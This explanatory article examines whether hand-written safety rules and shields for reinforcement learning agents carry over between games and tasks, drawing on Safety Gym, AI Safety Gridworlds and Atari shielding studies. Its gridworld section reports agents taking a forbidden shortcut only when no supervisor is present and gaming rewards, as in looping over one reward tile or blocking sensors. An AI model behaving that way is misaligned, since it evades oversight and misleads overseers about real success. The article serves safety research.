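# Do hand-written safety rules for reinforcement learning agents carry over to other environments?

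## What a safety rule is and what it means for one to carry over

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and some mistakes are unacceptable even once. One way to prevent them is a safety rule, a condition written by a person that blocks or penalizes an action. People usually write such a rule with one game or task in mind. Whether it still works in another game, or in the same game with faster traffic, depends on assumptions behind the rule that are often unstated.

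### Environments, policies and trial and error

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, or situations that can arise, and A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. R gives the reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Below, "environment" means a game or task modeled this way, and "dynamics" means its transition function.

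For example, in the Atari 2600 game Freeway, a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic. The state contains the positions of the chicken and the cars, the actions are up, down and stay, and each completed crossing earns a point. The dynamics determine how far each car travels in a step and what happens when a car hits the chicken.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards. At first it typically knows neither T nor R, so it has to explore. Under ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action it currently estimates to have the highest return.

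Random actions are harmless in a video game but dangerous on a street. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues separated poor actions from catastrophic ones: a self-driving car may crawl along while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. An agent that learns without a model of the dynamics avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized, so the penalty cannot prevent the first accident. Later accidents are possible too. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), even an agent that has stopped exploring and uses its best-known actions comes with no guarantee of safety. Accidents in a simulator hurt nobody, but what the agent learns there must still hold in the real world, where the dynamics differ.

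A safety layer is a component between the agent and the environment that checks each action the agent may take. It lets safe actions through and blocks unsafe ones, or replaces them with safe ones, before they take effect.

### Outcome rules, action rules and what connects them

Two kinds of safety rule can protect an agent crossing a road. An outcome rule, such as "No car may ever hit the agent", forbids a state or event but leaves open how to prevent it. An action rule, such as "Do not go up when a car is directly above", forbids an action in a described situation. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) used action rules like this in Freeway and in Crossroad, a simpler crossing game. In their notation, the forbidden combination is close(agent, car), N(agent, car) and action(up), where N stands for "to the north".

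A safety layer can apply the action rule directly, because the rule refers only to the present situation and the proposed action. The outcome rule refers to the future. To turn it into the action rule, the rule's author has to add a detector (a function that decides from the state or the screen whether a car is above the agent) and an assumption about how cars and the agent move.

The action rule assumes that a car stays in roughly the same column while the agent moves up. On a grid, the agent stands in column x, and a car in the next lane up stands in column c and moves v columns to the right per step. If the agent goes up, it meets the car when c + v = x, but the action rule tests for c = x. The two tests agree when v is close to zero. If v is 3, a car directly above the agent will have gone by the time the agent arrives, so the rule blocks a safe move. The rule also allows the agent to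 go up when a car is three columns to the left, and that car will hit it. These errors come only from the assumption about movement, since the outcome rule still describes what should not happen and the detector still reports correctly whether a car is above.

Nikonova and colleagues wrote rules about the relations between objects because, to define safety through state transitions, the agent would need a model of the dynamics, which it does not always have. However, they report using human knowledge of each environment's internal dynamics to construct the rules.

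*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) keeps the parts separate. Its method takes a safety specification, a function f that maps each state to a label, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters to the rule. A program then works out which actions to forbid. In one example, a 100-litre water tank, the outcome rule forbids the tank to overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep any setting for at least three seconds. The detector reads the water level. In the abstraction, up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and possibly none flow out. One action rule the program derives from these forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second would bring a tank holding 94 litres to its limit of 100.

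If the pipe is replaced with one that delivers up to 4 litres per second, the same calculation gives a limit of 87, and the old limit of 93 would let the tank overflow. The wording of the finished action rule doesn't show where its number came from, but anyone who kept the rule's parts could change one figure in the abstraction and compute the rule again. Saying that a rule carries over is therefore a claim about each part: that the outcome is still the one to forbid, that the detector still recognises it, and that the knowledge of the dynamics still identifies the right action to block.

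### Locally avoidable outcomes

Preventing some outcomes takes far more knowledge of the dynamics than preventing others. Saunders and colleagues introduced the term "locally avoidable" for a catastrophe that the agent can still avert by adjusting course just before it would happen. In their example from the video game Pong, a paddle that has to stay out of a zone at the bottom of the screen can do so by moving up at the last moment. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the critical error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. In their experiment, a person watched the agent and blocked its bad moves. They chose only locally avoidable outcomes, so this overseer needed no skill at the game.

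A rule's horizon is the number of steps ahead that it covers. One step is enough for the forbidden zone in Pong, but too short for a car heading towards a cliff, an example given by Alshiekh and colleagues. The driver has to slow down long before the edge, and the rule has to exclude every state from which the fall is inevitable. Freeway needs a horizon somewhere in between. Nikonova and colleagues use rules that cover one step, and they name this as the main reason unsafe actions remained, because sometimes the chicken is already in a position from which it cannot escape the car.

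Whether an outcome is locally avoidable depends on the dynamics as well as on the outcome. A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres on a dry road, where b is 8 metres per second squared, and 100 metres on ice, where b is 2. The rule "brake when an obstacle is within 30 metres" therefore prevents a collision on the dry road but not on ice.

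### What can differ between two environments

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that two tasks can differ in any component of the Markov decision process. It uses the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated running creature. A designer can change the space it may move in, the force its joints can apply, the physical laws or the reward. Video games provide less artificial examples. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the variants that the original designers built into three Atari cartridges to challenge human players, including 16 versions of Freeway and 32 of Space Invaders. Seven differences matter for a safety rule.

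- The layout can change, as when a self-driving car starts work in a different city.
- The dynamics can change. Some versions of Freeway give the vehicles constant speeds, others random ones.
- Observations can change while the game underneath stays the same. In half of the Space Invaders variants the invaders are invisible, and a hit on one of them lights up the rest only briefly.
- The available actions can differ. In Crossroad the agent can step left or right out of a car's way, and in Freeway it cannot.
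- Objects can change their meaning. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is usually deadly, but at times the player can eat it for extra points, and a rule against touching ghosts then forbids something useful.
- The agent itself can differ. The difficulty switch in Space Invaders widens the player's cannon, so a bomb that would have missed the narrow cannon hits the wide one.
- So can its reward. Crossroad takes off a point for a collision, whereas Freeway's reward ignores collisions altogether and gives the agent less reason of its own to stay clear of cars.

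Several of these often change together. Rusu and colleagues found that combinations of changes strongly affected how well trained agents coped with a new variant, beyond the effect of each change alone. They tested learned policies, not safety rules, but the same plausibly holds for rules. A rule written to handle faster bombs and, separately, zigzagging bombs may not handle bombs that are both faster and zigzagging.

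A compact way to describe such families of tasks is to add one variable, the context, which stays fixed during an episode and determines the dynamics, the reward, the starting states and the observations. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds its definitions on this idea, though it assumes that the set of actions is the same in every context. The question is then how a rule written for context c performs in context c′. The survey warns that one can easily construct contexts in which generalisation is impossible without strong knowledge of the new context. Similarly, for any rule that permits some action in some state, one can construct an environment where taking that action in that state is fatal. No useful action rule carries over to every conceivable environment, so anyone who claims that a rule carries over has to specify the range of environments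 they mean.

### Three measures of carrying over

A rule carries over to a new environment if it still prevents the forbidden outcome there, lets the agent complete the task, and needs little new human work.

The first thing to measure is how many violations the safety layer misses, counted in the new environment itself. A safety layer is sound if it never lets through an action that leads to the forbidden outcome. Much of the literature concerns shields, which are safety layers whose allowed actions a program computes from an outcome rule and a model of the dynamics. A shield may be proved sound only for that model. Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". For example, if the model omits wind, a drone can still hit a building even though the proof is correct.

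A safety layer can score perfectly on this measure alone and still be useless. In Freeway, a layer that forbids every action except "stay" keeps the chicken at the kerb, where no car can reach it. The layer misses no violations in light or heavy traffic, but the chicken never crosses the road. A common measure of generalisation, the gap between an agent's score in training and its score in new levels, has a similar flaw. An agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero because it does equally badly in both.

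So the second measure counts the safe actions that the layer blocks, and a layer that blocks many of them is over-restrictive. Saunders and colleagues had to balance the two errors when they trained a classifier to imitate their human overseer. They suggest setting its threshold for blocking very low at first, which causes many false alarms, and then raising it until the agent can learn the game.

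In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) call a shield safe if every policy that runs under it keeps the probability of reaching a bad state within an agreed limit, and permissive if it leaves every policy that was already safe unchanged. With a limit of zero, a shield can be both, although it may block most actions in an environment with a lot of chance, since any tiny risk counts. With a limit above zero, they prove that no shield can guarantee both in every environment. Suppose that chance sends the agent into one of two rooms with equal probability, that each room offers one harmless action and one fatal one, and that the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both is certain to reach a bad state. To stop the second policy, the shield has to block the fatal action in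 at least one room, which also changes a safe policy that takes the fatal action only in that room. Some needless blocking can therefore be unavoidable even in the environment for which the shield was built, so a fair test of whether the shield carries over compares the needless blocking in the new environment with the amount in the original one, not with zero.

The third measure is the human work needed to adapt the rule. An engineer who rewrites a rule from scratch for each game may get excellent results on the other two measures, but the rule has not carried over. Nikonova and colleagues wrote the rules for each of their test games by hand and called the work "both cumbersome and time-consuming". When people label examples instead of writing rules, Saunders and colleagues estimate the work by multiplying the time per label by the number of observations to label.

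Software can take over part of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool for small grid worlds in which the user states an outcome, such as the agent ending up in lava, and a single function call generates the model of the dynamics from the environment. For a new level of the same kind, the user can keep the outcome rule and generate a new model. This requires an environment that is itself a program from which another program can extract the dynamics, so somebody still has to supply the model for a robot on a pavement.

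## How benchmarks specify and detect unsafe behaviour

Counting the violations that a safety layer misses requires a definition of a violation and a program that detects one. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of environments for comparing agents, provide both. They specify unsafe behaviour in three main ways. Some score the agent with a second reward function that is hidden from the agent. Others assign a cost to each unsafe event and limit the total. The simplest method classifies each state of the environment as safe or unsafe.

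### A hidden performance function

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments for eight safety problems. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, in which the agent moves left, right, up or down for up to 100 steps. In several of them, it earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point per step. Every environment has a reward function R, which the agent learns from, and a performance function R*, which scores the agent on what the designers want it to do and which it never observes.

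In the "absent supervisor" environment, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. R deducts 30 points for stepping on the tile only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes, while R* always deducts them. Both give 50 points for reaching the goal and deduct 1 point per step. Suppose the short path takes 10 steps and the long one 16. With no supervisor, R gives 40 points for the short path and 34 for the long one, so an agent that maximizes R takes the short path. R* gives 10 points for the short path and 34 for the long one.

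A second environment, "boat race", gives the agent a reward of 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile while moving clockwise. R* is the winding number, the agent's total clockwise motion around the track minus its counter-clockwise motion. An agent that moves back and forth over one arrow tile collects as much reward as one that circles the track, but its winding number stays near zero.

Leike and colleagues call a task a specification problem when R and R* differ, as they do here. When the two are identical, they call it a robustness problem, because the difficulty comes from something other than the reward. In their lava world, for example, the bridge across a lava lake moves by one cell between training and testing.

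"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports results for two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, each trained for a million steps in each environment. Both algorithms took the short path when the supervisor was away and moved back and forth in the boat race, earning high reward but poor performance scores. In the shifted lava world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points per episode and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava. The failures on specification problems were to be expected because neither algorithm has a way to discover the performance function R*.

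R* also combines safety with task success. An agent that stands still for all 100 steps of "absent supervisor" scores −100, far below the 10 points of an agent that crosses the forbidden tile. Leike and colleagues intended this, because they treat R* as the true reward. But a low score could mean that an agent was unsafe or that it failed at the task, so anyone who wants to count missed violations and needless blocking separately has to split R* into its safety and task parts.

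R* also doesn't transfer easily to other environments. Leike and colleagues write that each performance function is "tailored to the specific environment" and does not necessarily generalise even to other instances of the same problem. Finding functions that do generalise is, in most cases, an open research question. Two of their environments, the boat race and a tomato-watering task, illustrate reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a loophole in its reward. The tomato-watering agent earns reward for every plant that looks watered, but it can put a bucket over its head that makes all of them look watered. R* there counts the plants that really are watered, while R* in the boat race uses a winding number. Neither measure works in the other environment, although both environments were designed to test the same kind of misbehaviour. The side-effects environment has another R*, which deducts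 points for pushing a box against a wall or into a corner.

The tomato patch's performance function, R*, also depends on knowing whether each plant is wet, which is easy for the programmer of a grid to check but may be hard for the owner of a gardening robot. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that outside such test environments, R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants. They also say that an agent trained with access to R* would not be progress, because the aim is a method that works in environments where nobody has written a performance function.

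### A cost signal with a budget

Safety Gym keeps safety apart from success. It is a suite of simulated robot tasks, and its release post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), presents it as a way to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. Its formal basis is the constrained Markov decision process. This is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₖ besides the reward, and a limit dᵢ for each. A policy is feasible if its expected cost stays within every limit, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest return. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine all the costs into one constraint for their experiments:

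maximize E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d.

The sums run over the steps of an episode. The cost cₜ is 1 if the agent does something unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise, and d is the budget.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can calculate the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer states the desired level of safety and leaves the penalty to the algorithm. Lagrangian methods, for example, maximize f − λg, where f is the return, g is the expected cost minus the budget, and λ is the size of the penalty. The algorithm raises λ while the expected cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below.

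Safety Gym has three robots (a simple one called Point, a wheeled one and a four-legged one) and three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. The robots may have to avoid five kinds of element:

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter;
- vases, which are fragile blocks that it must not touch or move;
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles;
- buttons other than the one it is supposed to press;
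- gremlins, which are moving objects.

The suite rearranges these elements at random at the start of every episode. Its 18 constrained environments use the same 0-or-1 cost for every robot, task and layout, so the detector for a hazard works unchanged in many environments. It works because the simulator has the positions of the robot and the hazard.

Only a budget of zero forbids an outcome entirely. Safety Gym lets the system's designer choose the budget, d. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the maintained successor to Safety Gym, uses a limit of 25 per episode in its experiments. If each step costs 0 or 1, a robot that spends 25 steps inside hazards in every episode complies. So does a robot that spends no steps inside hazards in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth, because the limit applies to the average. A rule such as "No car may ever hit the agent" corresponds to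 d = 0. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of an unsafe event is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to 0 for all the algorithms it compares on Safety-Gymnasium. Designers who want something in between can limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some value, or the average cost of the worst episodes.

Benchmark results show a strong conflict between earning reward and staying within safety limits. In six tasks where walking or swimming robots earn more by moving faster but must observe a speed limit, Ji and colleagues found that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, incurred about 7 to 38 times the permitted cost. They report that its Lagrangian version cut the cost by 98 percent and the reward by 45 percent. They also write that all the constrained algorithms stayed within the limit on these tasks, but their results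 include exceptions, the largest of which was 2.4 times the limit with a humanoid robot. On the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that the Lagrangian version of PPO had 2.6 percent of plain PPO's excess cost, meaning cost above the limit, but earned only 24 percent of its return. Another algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, had 59 percent of plain PPO's excess cost and earned 78 percent of its return.

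The same safety specification can differ in strength even between these two closely related suites. In Safety Gym's benchmark environments, each step inside a hazard costs 1. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation gives the cost as a multiplier times (size − distance), where size is the hazard's radius and distance is how far the agent is from its centre. If the radius is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1, a step at the centre costs 0.2 and a step near the edge costs almost nothing. Both suites draw the boundary of the unsafe area in the same place, but a designer who copies a budget of 25 from Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium would then allow at least 125 steps inside hazards instead of 25.

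A benchmark can forbid different outcomes for the same object in different levels. In the first constrained level of its goal task, Safety-Gymnasium places eight hazards and one vase, and the robot may knock the vase about without penalty. The second level has ten hazards and ten vases, and it penalises both touching a vase and setting it in motion. A program that detects contact with a vase works equally well in both levels, but contact is a violation only in the second.

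Other costs depend on details of a single task or robot body. Pressing a wrong button has zero cost for the first ten steps after the robot has pressed the right one, so the detector needs a timer as well as the robot's position. In a task where one robotic hand throws a ball to another, a forefinger joint can turn between −20 and 20 degrees, and the cost is 1 whenever its angle is outside the range from −10 to 10. This rule is exact and easy to check, but it can't be applied to a robot on wheels, which has no such joint.

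Ray and colleagues conjecture that constraints transfer between tasks more easily than rewards do. They argue that a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, whereas "do not physically strike a human" matters whatever the robot is building. This is persuasive for a rule that names the outcome to avoid, but they did not test the conjecture, and a function that detects a blow from one robot arm in one workshop may need rewriting for a different arm. They also discuss the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too.

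### A set of states labelled unsafe

The third kind of specification is a labelling function, L: S → {safe, unsafe}, which classifies every state as safe or unsafe. An agent satisfies the specification if it never enters an unsafe state. This specification combines an outcome rule with its detector, and it requires the same behaviour as a cost of 1 in every unsafe state with a budget of zero.

One of the gridworlds comes close to this form. In "island navigation", a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and at every step it receives its distance, in cells, to the nearest water. The distance must stay above zero, even during learning. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The exact distance reading did not prevent this because neither algorithm uses the constraint.

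Some recent software separates labelling a situation from judging whether it is safe. MASA's *Cost Function* documents a library in which one function labels each state, a second converts the labels into a cost, and a constraint then evaluates the whole episode. Suppose the label "lava" applies at 3 of an episode's 200 steps, and each of those steps costs 1. The agent satisfies a constraint that allows a total cost of 5 but violates one that forbids touching lava. Whether it satisfies a rule to reach the goal before touching lava depends on which happened first. MASA's *Constraints Tour* applies different constraints to the same environment and scripted actions, and shows that identical labels produce different safety metrics.

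Separating the constraint from the labelling limits what somebody has to rewrite for a new environment. MASA's *Safety Gridworlds* describes three grid tasks adapted from gridworld safety benchmarks, including island navigation, each with its own default labelling and cost functions. The constraint "never enter a state labelled unsafe" can stay the same for all three, but somebody still has to decide which states to label unsafe in each.

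### Forty-three rules for Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties by hand for a large part of the standard Atari collection. Each property marks certain states of one game as unsafe. The paper gives the number of games as 31 in the introduction and 30 in the section on the properties.

They call their choice of properties "highly subjective", and the properties vary widely. In Freeway, the chicken must avoid the cars. In Bowling, one property counts every failure to score a strike as unsafe, which tests for nearly perfect play more than for safety. Every game with lives also requires that the player not lose one.

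The complete state of an Atari game consists of 128 bytes of memory and a few registers and timers. A labelling function could in principle read the memory directly, but Giacobbe and colleagues found it hard to interpret, even for simple properties. They instead built three kinds of detector from the history of actions, the images on the screen, and the score and number of lives. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that runs the games, provides the score and number of lives.

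The first kind of detector checks the life counter and labels a state unsafe if the agent has fewer lives than in the previous state. The second tracks the score. In Boxing, the agent loses points only when the opponent hits it, and 100 hits knock it out, so the detector adds up the negative rewards and reports a violation when they reach −100.

The third kind examines pixels, either checking for certain colours in certain places on the screen or tracking the position of objects. Assault, a shooting game, needs such a test because a player who fires too often overheats the gun and loses a life, and the life counter drops in the same way when an enemy shoots the player. A detector can tell the two apart by checking the heat bar at the lower right of the screen. The simple graphics make these checks fast enough to run during play, but Giacobbe and colleagues report that pixel detectors took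 by far the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

They also singled out two groups of properties that they expected to be easy. A property is "shallow" if the agent could still have avoided each violation from some state at most 10 frames earlier. This quantifies the idea of a locally avoidable outcome. Overheating in Assault (Assault:overheat) is shallow because the agent can avoid it by not firing, right up to the last frame. Stepping off the court in the basketball game Double Dunk is also shallow, since the player only had to turn round a few frames before.

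A property is "minimal" if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10 percent of the human reference score. For example, Bowling:no-hit requires that the ball not miss all the pins, and an agent that violates it has hardly learned the game. The property is far from shallow, because the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the ball arrives. A rule that looks only a few frames ahead therefore can't prevent even this basic mistake.

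### How trained agents did without a shield

Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven agents trained with five algorithms (DQN, A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow). They started each game 30 times, each time letting it run for a different number of steps before the agent took over. After that, both the game and the agent were deterministic, so one run from each start covered every possibility. An agent satisfied a property only if none of the 30 runs violated it.

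Across the 301 combinations of seven agents and 43 properties, the agent satisfied the property in 72, or 24 percent. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties and satisfied the same 4, which account for 28 of the 72 successes. The other 44 successes fall among the remaining 15 properties, which the agents satisfied in about 42 percent of cases. The paper concludes that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time", which is hard to reconcile with these counts or with its own finding that no algorithm reached a safety score of 50 percent.

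The agents' failures did not match what people find difficult. Some agents never lost a life in games where people find that hard, while all seven overheated the gun in Assault. Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were minimal ones. Giacobbe and colleagues' explanation is that an agent has to satisfy a minimal property to score at all, so it learns to do so as a by-product of seeking reward, but it has much less reason to learn a precaution that hardly affects its score.

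The proportion of safe runs rose with the reward (r = 0.69), and differences in reward statistically account for about half of the variation in safety (r² = 0.48). Even for agents with high scores, the properties still had to be checked.

In most combinations, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the properties are insensitive to random variation in the game. However, the runs differed only in how long the game idled at the start. Other Atari experiments add randomness throughout the game, for example by repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. An agent that satisfied a property in all 30 runs could violate it under that kind of randomness.

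The agents are also dated, since the five algorithms come from between 2013 and 2018. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) builds on DreamerV2, a newer algorithm that learns its own model of the game. The figure of 72 in 301 describes the older agents, and an estimate for current ones would require testing them on the same 43 properties. The properties do not become outdated as algorithms change, and Giacobbe and colleagues later used them as the outcome rules for a shield.

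### Which detectors can serve another environment

The detectors differ greatly in how much of them somebody has to rewrite for the next environment.

| Detector | What it reads | What a new environment requires |
|---|---|---|
| Life counter | Number of lives before and after a step | Nothing, if the game reports lives |
| Score | Points lost, singly or in total | A new threshold, and a check that losing points still means the same thing |
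| Pixels | Colours in set places, or tracked objects | Usually a new program |
| Contact or distance in a simulator | Coordinates of the agent and of marked objects | Nothing for a new layout, but a new source of coordinates outside the simulator |
| Gridworld performance function | The true state of one grid | Usually a new function |

The life counter is the easiest to reuse because the Arcade Learning Environment already handles the details specific to each game. It reads the number of lives from a fixed place in the game's memory and reports it in a standard form. The pixel test for Assault has no such support and depends on the colour and position of one heat bar. Another game may show scenery in that corner of the screen.

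A change within a single game can also break one test for unsafe behaviour while another still works. In the Space Invaders variants with invisible invaders, a pixel test that locates the invaders finds nothing on most frames, but the life counter still works. Tests based on the score can fail without any visible sign. A test that infers collisions from lost points would work in Crossroad, but it would detect none in Freeway, where collisions don't affect the reward.

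An engineer can use the rule "do not lose a life" and its detector, the life counter, unchanged from game to game, but the counter detects only that one broad outcome. It cannot be used to specify "do not overheat the gun", and it registers a death only after it has happened. The engineer still has to work out which action to block in each game.

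## Rules that forbid an action in the present situation

Before each move, the simplest safety layer checks the present situation and the proposed action against a hand-written list of forbidden combinations. Nikonova and colleagues built a layer of this kind for five games, and their work shows which parts an engineer can reuse in another game and which parts they have to rewrite.

### Relations, rules and the check for a safe action

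The rules refer to relations between objects rather than to coordinates. The layer divides the space around the agent into cone-shaped sectors for direction, such as north, and into ranges for distance, such as close. It considers only objects within a region around the agent. In Freeway, a car directly above the chicken is described as close(agent, car) ∧ N(agent, car), where ∧ means "and". This description is the same in every lane, so one rule covers them all. However, it leaves out speed, so a slow car and a fast car in the same place get the same description.

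A safety rule pairs relations r₁ ∧ … ∧ rₘ with an action that is dangerous when all of them hold. An action is safe in a state if the action and the state's relations together match none of the rules. The layer tests every available action this way. When it replaces an unsafe action, it picks at random from the safe actions, or from all the actions if none are safe. The layer therefore gives no protection when every action matches a rule, because it does not rank actions by danger.

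### Safe ε-greedy

Nikonova and colleagues added this check to ε-greedy exploration, where ε is the probability of a random action. Their "safe ε-greedy" method has two versions. Guided exploration draws the random actions from the safe set but does not check the agent's other choices. Full guidance checks those choices too and replaces the unsafe ones. The difference matters more as training goes on, because designers usually lower ε over time. At ε = 0.05, guided exploration leaves 95 percent of decisions unchecked.

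Suppose that a car is directly above the chicken in Freeway and no other car is near. Under full guidance, one decision goes as follows:

1. A detector finds the positions of the chicken and the car.
2. The layer turns the positions into the relations close(agent, car) and N(agent, car).
3. The agent draws a random number between 0 and 1. The number is above ε, so the agent proposes the action with the highest estimated return, which is "up".
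4. The layer combines "up" with the two relations and finds a match in its list of rules, so "up" is unsafe.
5. The layer tests "down" and "stay". Neither matches a rule, and it picks "down" at random.
6. The chicken moves down. The agent stores this action and its result in the memory from which it learns.

Guided exploration would skip steps 4 and 5, so the chicken would walk into the car. If the number in step 3 had been below ε, both versions would have chosen at random between "down" and "stay".

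The replacement in step 5 is safe for the moment but may be a poor move. "Down" takes the chicken back towards the kerb, while "stay" would let it cross as soon as the car had passed. The layer could have picked the safe action with the higher estimated return, but safe ε-greedy doesn't use the estimates to choose a replacement.

### Results in five games

The five games were Crossroad, which has seven cars, and the Atari games Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating platforms to build an igloo and must not fall into the water. The main experiments used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action. Nikonova and colleagues gave all three agents the same network and settings and varied only how the agents selected actions. They trained each agent for 25,000 episodes (fewer than 20 million frames)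 and recorded the highest reward it reached.

| Game | Plain DQN | Guided exploration | Full guidance | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 | 4334.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2780 | 3558 | 3820 | 6951.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1155 | 1470 | 1670 | 1668.7 |

Both versions beat plain DQN in every game. Full guidance raised the maximum score by about 12 percent in Freeway, 37 percent in Ms. Pac-Man and 45 percent in Space Invaders. In Crossroad, plain DQN had still not learned to cross after 25,000 episodes, while both agents with rules did better than this from their first episode. The maximum score reflects only the best moment of training, so a small difference such as 490 against 470 in Frostbite means little. DQN is also an old algorithm, and the rules might improve a stronger learner's scores less.

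The agents with rules died or collided less often during training in all five games, but they still died sometimes, which Nikonova and colleagues attribute mainly to the one-step horizon. The reduction was smaller in some games than in others, and they cite Ms. Pac-Man as a game where the player has to plan several moves ahead to avoid a position in which death is certain. A longer horizon requires a model of the dynamics, which shields use.

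The higher rewards suggest that the rules did not block too many useful actions. However, Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which an agent has to act safely to do well, and suggest that this partly explains the gains. They acknowledge that the highest reward could in theory require an unsafe action, and they prioritize safety over reward. In a game that rewards risk, the same kind of layer could lower the score even if every rule were correct.

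Another experiment tested whether a penalty could replace the rules. It used a version of Crossroad that gave agents 1 point for crossing and nothing otherwise, but added a DQN agent that also lost a point for each collision. This agent did no better than plain DQN or the agents with rules.

### What the five games had in common

The language of relations, the check for a match and the two versions of safe ε-greedy were the same in all five games, but the safety rules differed.

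The rules for Crossroad and Freeway are nearly identical. In both games, "up" is unsafe when a car is directly above, and similar rules cover the other directions. If the cars moved at similar speeds, an engineer could plausibly use the Crossroad rules in Freeway, where the rules for moving left and right would never apply. Using the Freeway rules in Crossroad would leave sideways moves unchecked.

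The rule for ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man resembles the one for cars in Freeway, but it needs an exception for when the ghosts are edible. In Frostbite, the condition is reversed, because "down" is safe only if there is a platform beneath the player. Replacing the word "car" with "platform" in the Freeway rules would prevent the player from ever landing on one. In Space Invaders, the bullets come to the player, so staying put is the dangerous action when one is close.

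Nikonova and colleagues did not run the rules for one game unchanged in another, so their experiment shows that a method can be reused but does not test whether a fixed set of rules carries over. They write that their method extends easily to any other domain "with well-defined safety rules", but someone still has to define those rules.

### Compulsory rules and rules that fade

A rule can also help an agent to learn faster, and then it need not apply for ever. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined DQN with rules that recommend actions. Each rule has a condition and a set of acceptable actions. If several conditions hold at once, the layer keeps only the actions that all the active rules accept. When the agent proposes a different action, the layer replaces it with probability

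Pₜ = p₀ · γᵗ,

where t counts time steps. Here γ is the rate at which a rule's influence fades, not the discount factor for rewards.

A safety rule has p₀ = 1 and γ = 1, so it is compulsory at every step. An acceleration rule has γ below 1. In the experiments γ was 0.8, so the layer enforces the rule with about 11 percent probability at t = 10 and 1 percent at t = 20. The rule is expected to make better decisions than an untrained network, so it should be enforced less often as the network improves.

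The only safety rule in the experiments forbade the agent in a grid world to step into a neighbouring trap. The agent lost 600 points for falling into a trap and 1 point for an ordinary move, and gained 100 for reaching the goal. It never entered a trap, even at the start of training. Checking one step ahead was enough because the traps do not move and the agent can always stop beside one. In Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, where the cars and ghosts move, agents with one-step rules still died sometimes.

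The acceleration rules were simple strategies for three other games. In Breakout, for example, the rule was to move the paddle towards the ball. The rules cut the time needed to reach a fixed reward by 32 percent in Breakout, 20 percent in Flappy Bird and 8 percent in a shooting game called Space War.

Zhang and colleagues changed the screen size of Space War, trained a new agent with the same acceleration rules, which tell the player's plane to move towards the nearest enemy, and found a similar improvement. "Left of the player" and "right of the player" mean the same on a screen of any size, so this was only a weak test of whether the rules carry over. It also didn't test safety, and moving towards enemies can even be dangerous, since a collision with an enemy plane ends the episode.

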